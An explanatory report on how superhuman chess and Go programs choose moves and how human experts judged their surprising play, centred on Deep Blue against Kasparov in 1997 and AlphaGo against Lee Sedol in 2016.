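# Superhuman game-playing programs and the problem of judging play that no human can match

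## How chess and Go programs choose moves, and how their play is judged

Superhuman game-playing programs beat the best human players in ordinary play. Their arrival is usually dated to 1997 in chess and 2016 in Go. Professionals and amateurs have studied, copied and disputed the programs' moves ever since, which makes these two games the longest-running example of experts trying to judge a system that outperforms them.

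A judge is whoever or whatever decides that a move or answer was good, whether a person, a game result, another program or a proof. A teacher can mark a pupil's work because the teacher knows more, but a judge much weaker than a program often cannot tell whether the program's strange move is an error or rests on something the judge has missed. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a Go move that commentators first took for a slip, and it went on to win the game. Some years later, researchers exposed errors in the strongest public Go program by building an opponent that beat it, even though ordinary amateurs could beat that opponent. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the system under judgment. Unlike moral and legal questions, games provide at least some ground truth, because every game ends with a score.

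### The rules that matter

The aim in chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Many games end in a draw, which gives each side half a point. The pieces have rough exchange values (a rook is worth about five pawns, a queen about nine), so adding up the values of each side's remaining pieces gives a decent first guess at which side is better off. Captured pieces never return, so the board empties as the game goes on, and computers have solved every position with only a few pieces left.

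Go has simpler rules than chess and a bigger board. Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and a stone never moves once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three on the edge and two in the corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position, so the players can't capture and recapture the same stone endlessly.

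Most of the fighting concerns life and death, meaning whether a surrounded group can permanently avoid capture. A group lives if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The attacker would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone placed in either would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor link up with a living group is dead, even while its stones remain on the board. When two neighbouring enemy groups both lack eyes, each may try to capture the other first, and the liberty count usually decides the race. A group with four liberties loses to one with five even if its side moves first, and if both have four, whoever moves first wins. A beginner can learn to do this count. The later attack on the Go program KataGo depended on the program misjudging the danger to one large group.

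A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, which the Chinese rules use, each side counts the points its stones occupy plus the empty points that only its stones border. White also gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. Human players usually stop before capturing every dead stone, then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp–Taylor rules, a common choice for computer Go, omit this step, so an uncaptured dead stone can prevent the opponent from counting the empty points around it. A program that passes too soon can therefore lose a game that human players would have scored as its win.

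To even out a game of Go between players of unequal strength, the weaker player can take Black and place several handicap stones on the board before play begins. The number of stones needed for even results is a measure of the gap in strength.

### How a program picks a move

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, combined deep search with an evaluation function, a formula that people wrote and tuned to score positions. Such a program considers each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores the positions it reaches by adding up material, king safety, pawn structure and other features. It then works backwards through the tree, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, assuming the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. A shortcut called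 alpha-beta avoids most of this work. If move A guarantees an even position, and one reply to move B wins a rook for the opponent, the program can reject B without examining the other replies.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, attributed its success to a chess search engine on a single chip, massively parallel hardware, a strong emphasis on search extensions (looking further along selected lines), a complex evaluation function (the formula that scores positions) and a database of grandmaster games. The chess knowledge came from people, and an engineer could in principle trace why one position scored higher than another to terms in the evaluation function.

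Go resisted this approach for a long time. The first player in chess has 20 legal moves and the first player in Go has 361. Go also has no material count worth the name, since the worth of a stone depends on whether its group will live, and that may take dozens of moves to come out. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, replaced the written formula with neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. A policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move. A value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it. (In later programs these are two outputs, or "heads", of a single network.)

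The networks on their own already play a respectable game, but their main job is to steer a search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo-style programs use it. The program builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. To add a position it walks down from the current one, choosing a move at each step, until it steps off the part of the tree that it has already built. The networks evaluate the new position, and the program folds the result into a running average for every position along the path. Each walk counts as one visit. When the program itself is to move at a position $x$, the walk takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

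$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far below that move, $\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for it, $S$ counts the positions already in the tree at and below a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy network but have been searched little. At the opponent's turns the signs flip and the walk takes the lowest value.

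In an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 1 and suppose the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a policy probability of 0.50, 49 visits and an average value of 0.60, so its total is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Move B has a probability of 0.10, 4 visits and an average of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75. B gets the next visit despite its lower average. Unless B's average rises, A is ahead again two visits later. When the search ends, the program plays the most visited move, or picks one at random with odds that heavily favour the most visited.

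This design has two weaknesses. The search can ignore a move for thousands of visits if the policy network gives it a probability near zero. If the value network misjudges a whole type of position, the error enters the average at every node above such a position in the search tree. More visits correct many of these errors, but not necessarily all of them.

The same search also produces the training data. In self-play, the program plays both sides of a game, and training then adjusts the policy network towards the moves the search chose and the value network towards the game's actual result. The improved networks make the search stronger, which in turn produces better training data. The first AlphaGo began with records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none, and AlphaZero extended the method to other games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General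 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, with no knowledge beyond the rules, and beat a world-champion program in each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that earlier strong chess and shogi programs had all relied on alpha-beta search with hand-made rules of thumb. It also cautions that "general" describes the learning method, since a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

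AlphaZero's training used thousands of specialised processors. KataGo, the program behind much of the later evidence about Go, needed far less computation. Its creator, Wu (2019), reported a fifty-fold reduction over comparable methods in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had used thousands for two weeks. Volunteers then continued the training. By the time Wang and colleagues examined KataGo, its strongest network had trained on roughly 57 million games against itself. No person judged any of the moves in those games, and the only ground truth used in training was the final score.

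### Elo ratings, and when programs passed the best humans

Chess and Go players measure strength by results, most often on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, then

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

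If A is rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so A should score around 91 points in 100 games. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.76. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, times a constant, which is 10 for top chess players. With the 400-point advantage, A gains 0.9 rating points for a win and drops 9.1 for a loss.

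Ratings change mostly after upsets, so a player who never loses is hard to rate. Under the rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), the rating difference for a perfect score is "necessarily indeterminate" and is set at a notional 800 points. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) describes a rule change under which a player rated above 2650 gains nothing by beating someone rated more than 735 points lower. Superhuman programs are always hard to rate in this way, at least when they play people.

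Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength indirectly, through an earlier program, ELF OpenGo. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Statistically, that record supports only a win rate above about 83%, a lead of less than 300 Elo points. Wang and colleagues assumed somewhat more, that ELF at 80,000 visits per move would win at least 90% of its games against the best living player. They then linked ELF to KataGo through games between programs. With no search, KataGo's strongest network was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits per move it was rated 3,063, inside the world's top 500, and with 512 visits it reached 4,500, when the top human was rated 3,845. It surpassed the best humans at roughly 128 visits.

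The ordering is more reliable than the precise figures. Each step in the estimate assumes that rating differences add up, so that if X is 800 points better than Y and Y is 800 better than Z, then X is 1,600 better than Z. The authors acknowledge this assumption. They also checked the no-search figure against the ranks of KataGo accounts on a public Go server. That check gave the level of a top-100 European player, which is consistent with their estimate.

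Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion in 1997, and later programs on ordinary computers removed any doubt left by that single match. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals of his generation, in four games out of five in 2016, and AlphaZero followed the next year. In this report, "superhuman" means able to beat the best humans in ordinary match play, not better than humans in every position.

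### Four ways to judge a stronger player

Match results are the most natural check on a program's play. Even a complete beginner can judge them, given the rules and enough games. But a score reflects the whole game and is weak evidence about any single move, because a strong program can blunder and still win. Match results also don't show how a program plays in positions that its usual opponents never bring about.

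An expert can also judge a single move by working out its consequences. This works well when a short sequence exposes the error, as when a group in Go dies in five moves, but badly when the move's purpose depends on consequences too far ahead for the expert to work out, or when the move breaks a convention the expert has never had reason to doubt.

Another program that is at least as strong can judge a program's moves, or the same program can search the position again with many more visits. Most players now check their games this way. But programs that learned by the same method may misjudge the same positions, and then their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

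Proof can settle whether a move is correct only in positions simple enough to search to the end of the game. Endgame tablebases give the proven result of every chess position with few pieces, but nothing comparable exists for the opening position of chess or for Go on a full board.

### Average case and worst case

Match results and ratings measure average-case performance, which is how well a player does in typical play. Worst-case performance is how badly the same player can do against the opponent that suits it least. The two can be very different. In a rock-paper-scissors club where eight members in ten throw scissors and the rest split evenly between rock and paper, a newcomer who always throws rock wins 80% of rounds, loses 10% and soon ranks first, but anyone who notices the pattern can beat the newcomer every round by throwing paper.

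In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more a perfectly adapted opponent can earn against that player than perfect play by both sides would yield. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, perfect play yields an average of zero. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1. One who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. One who picks evenly at random has an exploitability of zero. That player would also average zero in a club of scissors players, and so would look mediocre in a table of results despite being impossible to exploit.

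In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. This pattern is called non-transitivity, and no rating system that gives each player a single number can represent it. If one player always played rock, another always paper, and a third always scissors, they would end up with equal ratings. The Elo formula would then predict an even contest between any two of them, although the outcome of every round is certain.

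Until a few years ago, there were decent arguments that none of this should worry a Go player. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that real games such as Go grow more transitive as skill rises, so circles should be a problem only for beginners. Self-play would also presumably have found and removed the easy exploits already. But real training only approximates the ideal, and optimal play in Go is out of reach, so every program must have weak spots. It was not known whether anyone could find them easily.

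A program's loss doesn't by itself show a specific weakness, because the opponent might be a better player. Wang and colleagues tested for such weaknesses with an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one particular program (the victim). The adversary shows a specific weakness if it beats the victim but loses to a third player that the victim beats. The adversary that defeated KataGo met this test, since it lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

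An adversary that beats a program gives a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. No method gives a useful upper bound for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible states. If a search finds no winning adversary, the program may be sound, or the search may have been too short or started in the wrong place. Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced against KataGo and analyzed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited the weakness before them.

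## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. He had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 the year before, and most experts expected him to win again. Kasparov was as well qualified as anyone alive to judge a chess move, yet within three games he resigned a position he could probably have drawn, apparently because he trusted the machine's calculation. He then suggested that people were choosing the machine's moves, because he thought one of them was too good for a computer.

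Deep Blue had changed a lot since 1996. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gave IBM's figure of roughly 200 million positions per second, twice the earlier speed, for a computer with hundreds of purpose-built chess chips. IBM had also employed the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time since August 1996 to test the program and improve its chess knowledge. Much of the effort went into types of position that computers were known to play badly. The machine's logs record searches to a nominal depth of 11 or 12 plies (a ply is one move by one side), and the search extensions that Campbell, Hoane and Hsu emphasised followed some lines much further.

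Kasparov's preparation did not suit Deep Blue. By his own account, he followed the usual advice for beating computers, which was to avoid early fights, play slowly and wait for the machine to misplace its pieces. Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer-chess researchers, thought he had refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs.

### The rook move in game 1

The advice worked in game 1. Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and his advancing pawns won the game. On move 44, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, which did nothing to slow the pawns. (Chess notation names a square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side.) Kasparov then pushed a pawn to within one square of becoming a queen, and the game ended.

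In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver described this move in his book *The Signal and the Noise*, drawing on an interview with Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders. By his account, a fault in the program produced the rook move, Kasparov took it for a sign of very deep calculation, and this misreading unsettled him for the rest of the match. The evidence for the fault is much stronger than the evidence for its effect on Kasparov.

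Campbell gave a first-hand account of the fault in an interview that UALR Public Radio (2014) carried. He said that Deep Blue was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one. Coldewey, in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, adds that the bug made the program pick a move at random when it was cornered, and that the engineers thought they had already fixed it. This is mostly one man's recollection, but Campbell was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing error. The rook move did not cause Deep Blue's loss, since Campbell says that any expert in the audience could see it was already losing.

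Kasparov's interpretation of the move is much less certain. Boyd (2015) quotes Nate Silver's claim that Kasparov concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence." That conclusion would be understandable, because a player who has calculated that every defence loses has no reason to prefer one to another. A pointless move could therefore mean that the machine had looked further ahead than anyone else. But Campbell said only that the bug "may have" misled Kasparov, and Boyd grants that nobody will ever fully understand its effect on his play.

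Kasparov's statements at the time suggest that game 2 unsettled him more than game 1. Two weeks after the match, he wrote in *Time* that his strategy had "worked perfectly in Game 1" and that game 2 had "left a scar". Schaeffer and Plaat, who quote the article at length, watched the games in New York. They describe Kasparov as exuberant when he came down to the auditorium after game 1, and write that the machine had played exactly as he expected. They don't mention the rook move. Kasparov may still have worried about it privately, but that possibility isn't enough to support the popular story that a software bug beat the world champion.

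Later retellings confused the facts further. Ubergizmo (2012) places the rook move in game 1, but World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) describes a film whose story centers on the 44th move of game 2. Deep Blue's 44th move in that game was a king move out of check. Klint Finley noted that accounts disagree about which of the first two games the puzzling move belongs to, then applied to it grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined move of "defending while ahead to cut out any hint of countermoves". Deep Blue was never ahead at the end of game 1. Seirawan was talking about game 2, so Finley's version attributes one of the best moves of the match to a bug.

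### The bishop move in game 2

Kasparov had Black in game 2 and chose a closed position, the kind that computers were supposed to handle badly. Deep Blue squeezed him for the whole game. On move 26 it pushed a pawn on the side of the board where nothing much was happening, opening a second front against a position already under pressure. The grandmaster John Nunn, in notes that Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, reproduces, called this stunning for a computer, and none of the home programs he tried found it at tournament speed. (Albert Silver is an editor at the chess news site ChessBase, not the statistician.)

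Ten moves later, Deep Blue made the choice that Kasparov could not get over. It could have moved its queen to b6 and won two pawns, but Black could then have advanced a pawn from e5 to e4, freeing his trapped bishop and queen. According to a chess column in The Independent, the grandmasters in the audience predicted the queen move. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then placed its bishop on e4, directly in front of the pawn that Black needed to push. Black could then only wait.

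After game 3, Kasparov said publicly that he could not explain this. He insisted that he knew how computers played, that only the world's top players could find the bishop move, and that human players might have been involved. When he wrote for *Time*, he still marvelled at the machine's "very human sense of danger", which he thought might be worth a Nobel Prize.

Schaeffer and Plaat attributed the apparent sense of danger to a longer search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, against a normal allowance of three. It first chose the queen move, but that move's score dropped as the search went deeper and reached the lines in which Kasparov got counterplay for his pawns. The program switched moves several times before settling on the bishop move, which kept its gains without allowing that counterplay.

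Later programs support Deep Blue's choice. For *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), Albert Silver gave the position after Black's 35th move to Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, three of the strongest programs of the time, and all of them chose the pawn exchange. Komodo rated White about 0.84 of a pawn better after it. The programs also found nothing wrong with the queen move, provided that White followed it with the bishop move instead of taking pawns. Deep Blue's move, which supposedly no computer would find, was therefore one of at least two good options.

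This undercuts Kasparov's reason for suspicion, though it can't show where the move came from in 1997. Readers commented under the article that what a program finds in 2015 doesn't prove what Deep Blue could find on its own in 1997. Nunn had found that year that most computers, including the leading commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, took the pawns immediately. The logs IBM released in 2000 are better evidence. Benjamin wrote in the same discussion that they show every move as the program's preferred line just before it played it. One commenter replied that IBM could have edited them. That is possible, but IBM would then have had to forge the logs as well as hide a grandmaster, and nobody has produced evidence of either.

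IBM's dual role as Kasparov's opponent and the match organiser made it easier to suspect cheating. Kasparov complained in *Time* that he still hadn't received the complete printouts of the machine's calculations, whereas Benjamin maintains that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov wrote that after twenty years his answer to whether IBM had cheated had changed from "I don't know" to no, although he still objected to how the company had behaved.

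### The resignation

The bishop move decided the character of game 2, but Kasparov resigned without seeing a possible defense. On move 45 Deep Blue played a rook to a6, attacking his queen. Exchanging queens would have lost, but he could have moved his queen to e3 and given up his bishop. If White took the bishop, Black would play his rook to e8, threatening either to win a bishop back or to draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. Another column in The Independent, written during the match, gave White's best attempt to avoid this, a pawn move to h4, and Black's answer, a pawn move to h5, whose purpose becomes clear only many moves later.

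Kasparov's team found out before he did that he had missed a draw. They waited until lunch the next day and told him after he had had a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes and agreed.

Deep Blue's search had also missed the draw. The log for move 45 lists a queen exchange as the expected reply at each of the last three search depths and rates Deep Blue about 1.6 pawns ahead. Schaeffer and Plaat put the drawing line a few plies beyond what the search could reach. Deep Blue played what Albert Silver calls a howler, and Kasparov resigned in reply. The Chess Programming Wiki attributes the resignation to Kasparov's confidence that the machine would not have blundered into a draw. If that's right, this is a better documented case of mistaking a program's error for deep play than the rook move in game 1. If game 2 had been drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would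 have finished 3–3.

Engine analysis mostly indicates that Kasparov could have drawn the final position, but nobody has proved it. A move before the rook went to a6, Komodo 8 evaluated White as about two pawns ahead. With the rook on a6, it found the queen move to e3 within seconds and cut White's lead to 0.40. The position has 20 pieces, far too many for an endgame tablebase, and people have kept looking for a White win. In a 2017 forum thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL answered one such attempt from ten years earlier with a Stockfish 8 line in which Black reaches a score of 0.00. Another poster insisted that White wins in all lines. A third reported that Kasparov had changed his mind in *Deep Thinking* and now thought the game was lost when he resigned. The other engine lines in the thread favour the draw.

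### What one puzzling move can tell a judge

Kasparov said he was suspicious because a program brilliant enough to find the bishop move had overlooked an "easy" draw a few moves later. That would be a fair reason to suspect a human, since a player who finds very hard moves seldom misses easy ones. But difficulty for Deep Blue depended on how far it had to search, regardless of how a move looked to a grandmaster. A long search could find the bishop move, and the draw lay just out of reach. Kasparov missed the draw too, as Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out. He treated the machine's good moves as evidence about the rest of its play, as one properly does with people, and this led him to give it both too much credit in the final position and too little for the bishop move.

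The rook move in game 1 shows how little a judge can learn from a single move that makes no sense. Suppose a judge is deciding between two explanations, deep calculation ($D$) and a fault ($F$), after seeing a move whose point is invisible ($E$). Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid F)}$$

The move affects the judge's odds only through the last fraction. Suppose that 60% of moves based on calculation beyond the judge's reach look pointless, and that 80% of faulty moves do. (These numbers are invented, but both should be high.) The fraction is then 0.75. If a judge began 80% confident that the move came from deep calculation, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is 75% confidence. A judge who began at 20% ends up at about 16%, so the two still disagree almost as much as before.

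The bishop move is a different case, because Kasparov saw its strength at once. If computers never played such moves, it was strong evidence of human help. His belief that they never did came from his experience with commercial programs, and Nunn's tests suggest that he was right about those. But the move was also what one would expect if Deep Blue had become much better than the commercial programs, and Kasparov had prepared for the match on the assumption that it hadn't.

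A judge in this situation needs evidence beyond the move itself. The logs could have provided it if IBM had handed them over promptly and in full. Another option was to set up the position again on the same machine, with the same settings and time, and see what it played. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, with advance access to the logs of ten other games. IBM refused and dismantled the machine. Benjamin attributes this to indifference, since the company had finished with chess and had nothing to gain from another match.

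## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016

DeepMind was more open about its machine than IBM had been. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol five times in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, and that September the company published commentaries on all five games. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) reports that they include the program's assessments during play. Outsiders can therefore compare experts' judgments at some points with AlphaGo's estimates at the same moves. They could not do this for Deep Blue until IBM released the logs, three years after that machine's match.

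Lee, who held 18 world titles, expected to win easily. He had looked at the games in which AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, he concluded that it played like a top amateur. At a press conference covered in *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (Lee and Park, 2017), he recalled predicting that he would win every game or lose just one. His assessment of the games he saw may have been right, but DeepMind trained the program for another five months, with Fan advising, and Lee lost the first three games.

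AlphaGo and Lee played under the conditions of a serious match between equals. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a match diary by DeepMind's chief executive, lists Chinese rules, no handicap stones, a komi of 7.5 points and two hours of thinking time each, followed by three one-minute countdown periods.

### The shoulder hit in game 2

AlphaGo had Black in game 2. Near the end of the first hour it played move 37 on the thinly occupied right side of the board, where Lee had a lone white stone on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo put its stone on the fifth line, diagonally below Lee's. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and limits its influence on the centre.

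A shoulder hit against a stone on the third line is routine, because if the opponent pushes along underneath, each new stone secures only two points between itself and the edge. When the shoulder hit is against a stone on the fourth line, each new stone secures three, which professionals had learned to regard as too much to give away. The timing of the move was also odd. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report in *Wired* that AlphaGo was in essence abandoning a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere.

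One commentator called the move very strange and another took it for a mistake. In the Barbican Centre's account of the game, a commentator checks his screens for an error while saying "I think we're seeing an original move." Lee left the room, and after he came back he took almost fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, watching in Seoul, didn't understand the move at first either. After about ten seconds he saw how it fitted the stones already on the board, and he kept calling it beautiful.

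After the match, Google, which owns DeepMind, announced that the probability of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. The figure came from a policy network that had learned from the games of strong human players. It estimates how likely people are to play the move and has no bearing on whether the move is good. The commentators' surprise is the same evidence, since it also reflects how rarely professionals played that way. AlphaGo chose the move based on its search and what it had learned by playing against itself.

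Opinion of the shoulder hit changed within a day. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a Go programmer's post published on the date of the game, explained what the move did. AlphaGo had made a threat at move 15 that professionals usually save for much later, and had added a supporting stone at move 29. The shoulder hit made these stones work together, and Black ended up with ten points of territory in the area. Motherboard reported that Lee said that evening that AlphaGo's moves had never seemed unreasonable to him. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying that he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move, and that "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

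Fan and Kierulf had reasons that another player could check on the board. The win was a weaker reason to change one's mind about move 37. Lee resigned after 211 moves, which proves that the move was not bad enough to lose AlphaGo the game against Lee as he played that day. Because 174 moves followed it, the win can't show that the move was the best available, or even that it helped. The professional Yoo Changhyuk, quoted in Hassabis's diary, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, during his countdown periods.

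In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the move "decisive" and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. That may be true, but a strong player makes use of whatever stones are on the board, so most stones in a won game look well placed by the end. Professionals watching the game did not see the move as decisive. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident from the midway point, when the commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

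Later programs provided better evidence about move 37. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from the Go review service AI Sensei, analysed the game with KataGo, which would have played one other exchange first and then the same shoulder hit. By then programs of this kind were far stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo. The CWI's *AlphaGo* page records that AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version that had played Lee. Agreement between two programs with similar training isn't proof, but move 37 was very probably a good move, perhaps played one exchange too early.

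### The wedge in game 4

Lee had already lost the match when he took White in game 4. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) gives the American professional Michael Redmond's account of Lee's strategy. Lee took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework around the centre, and planned to break into it at the last minute. He had been trying this since game 2 without success. By the middle of game 4 it seemed to be failing again, and AlphaGo's value network estimated the program's chance of winning at around 70%.

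After thinking for about half an hour, Lee played move 78, placing a white stone directly between two black stones in the middle of the board. Players call this a wedge. A wedge separates the stones on either side of it if Black can't capture it. According to later analysis, Black's best answer was to play directly below the white stone, leaving it with one liberty and threatening to capture it on the next turn. AlphaGo played one point to the left of that point.

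Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", a post reproduced in Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. He then corrected himself, saying that the mistake was move 79, the reply to the wedge, and that AlphaGo had only come to that "realisation" around move 87. In a further message, which SMARTmania quotes, he explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

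AlphaGo was therefore in trouble for eight moves, four by each player, without its own estimate showing it. Hassabis's team traced the loss to a particular move at which the estimate had given no warning, and this is the evidence that the program misjudged its position. The 70% figure alone would not show a misjudgment, since a program whose 70% estimates are accurate should still lose about three in ten of those games.

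Once AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances fell, its play got much worse. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. He connects this with the program's goal, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. That worked well while AlphaGo was ahead. A human player who is behind usually keeps the game close and waits for an error, but AlphaGo had no reason to prefer a narrow loss to a heavy one. It resigned after Lee's move 180.

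### DeepMind's explanation, and what it leaves unexplained

The next morning Hassabis said that AlphaGo had given move 78 a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37. Under the search formula from the first section, a probability this low can greatly delay the search from examining a move. Suppose the constant $\alpha$ is 1, and the move that looks best has an average value of 0.55 for the side to play, a policy probability of 0.5 and nearly all the visits so far. A second move, not yet examined, starts at 0.50. If its policy probability is 0.01, its total overtakes the leader's after about 100 visits and the search examines it. If the probability is 0.0001, this takes about 260,000 visits. Until then the search has not examined any of the positions that follow the move.

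AlphaGo found move 37 despite the move's low probability. This may be partly because it was searching on its own turn, when every visit starts from the current position. A possible reply by the opponent receives only the visits that pass through the move before it.

This explains why AlphaGo didn't anticipate the wedge, but not why it replied badly, since the probability of Lee's playing the move no longer mattered once the stone was on the board. Go players discussed the reply in a forum thread opened on the day of the game, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016). One poster suggested that AlphaGo could normally reuse analysis from earlier turns but had almost none for a move it had barely considered, so its search was much shallower than usual. Another answered with a chart showing that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so over move 79. He argued that more time would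 hardly have helped, because AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high for another eight moves. On this view, the value network was misjudging the whole type of position, and deeper search would have repeated the error.

Outsiders couldn't settle this, and for a while neither could DeepMind. Garlock writes that top members of the team were still trying to understand the mistake the day after the game and went over it with Redmond at breakfast. In June 2016 Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, gave a talk at Leiden University. In *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, the poster wineandgolover, who was not at the talk and was asking for a transcript, reported Huang as saying that the team had solved the problem and that AlphaGo now found the right reply in the same position. If the report is accurate, a newer version got this position right, but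 that doesn't show it had no trouble with similar ones.

### Whether the wedge works

On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). By the next day he had gone through the variations carefully and was convinced that the move didn't work. Opinion was also divided in the forum thread within hours of the game. One poster reported that the Chinese professional Gu Li had called the move divine, while the professional Myungwan Kim, commentating for the American Go Association, couldn't find a way to make it work if Black answered correctly.

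The right answer was hard for some very strong players to see. In the same thread, Solomon argued that the point below the wedge was better than the one AlphaGo chose, and noted that neither Gu Li nor Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, had discussed that move in the online commentaries he linked. Another poster reported that the professional An Younggil had admitted missing it while watching. A British amateur found this odd, since it was one of the first two moves that had occurred to him.

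Later engine analysis mostly supports the sceptics. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo's evaluation of game 4 still had Black comfortably ahead after the wedge. An amateur ran a similar test in 2018 with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. In five million simulations, Leela Zero never tried the wedge as a move for White. With the wedge on the board, it chose the same reply as AlphaGo, even after a million simulations. It then departed from AlphaGo's moves at move 83, and when it played both sides from there, Black won. One game with a small network doesn't prove much, but it suggests that AlphaGo could still have won after move 79. Leela Zero also made the same error as AlphaGo, as one would expect if the fault lay partly in how such programs learn and search.

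Move 78 fails against best play, but Lee wasn't facing best play. If every move in a position loses to a perfect opponent, the sensible choice is the one the actual opponent is most likely to get wrong. Solomon thought Lee was simply looking for the strongest move, which happened to be the most complicated too. Song Taegon, a Korean commentator, believed Lee had learned to read AlphaGo better by game 4. In a 2020 television appearance reported in Kim's *Lee Sedol*, Lee said he won one game because luck was on his side.

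### Why commentators couldn't tell a good surprise from a bad one

Experts mistook AlphaGo's move 37, a strong move, for an error. Move 79 was a real error, but AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning didn't change. In both cases, live viewers saw a program stronger than the commentators play a move the commentators wouldn't have chosen or hadn't expected.

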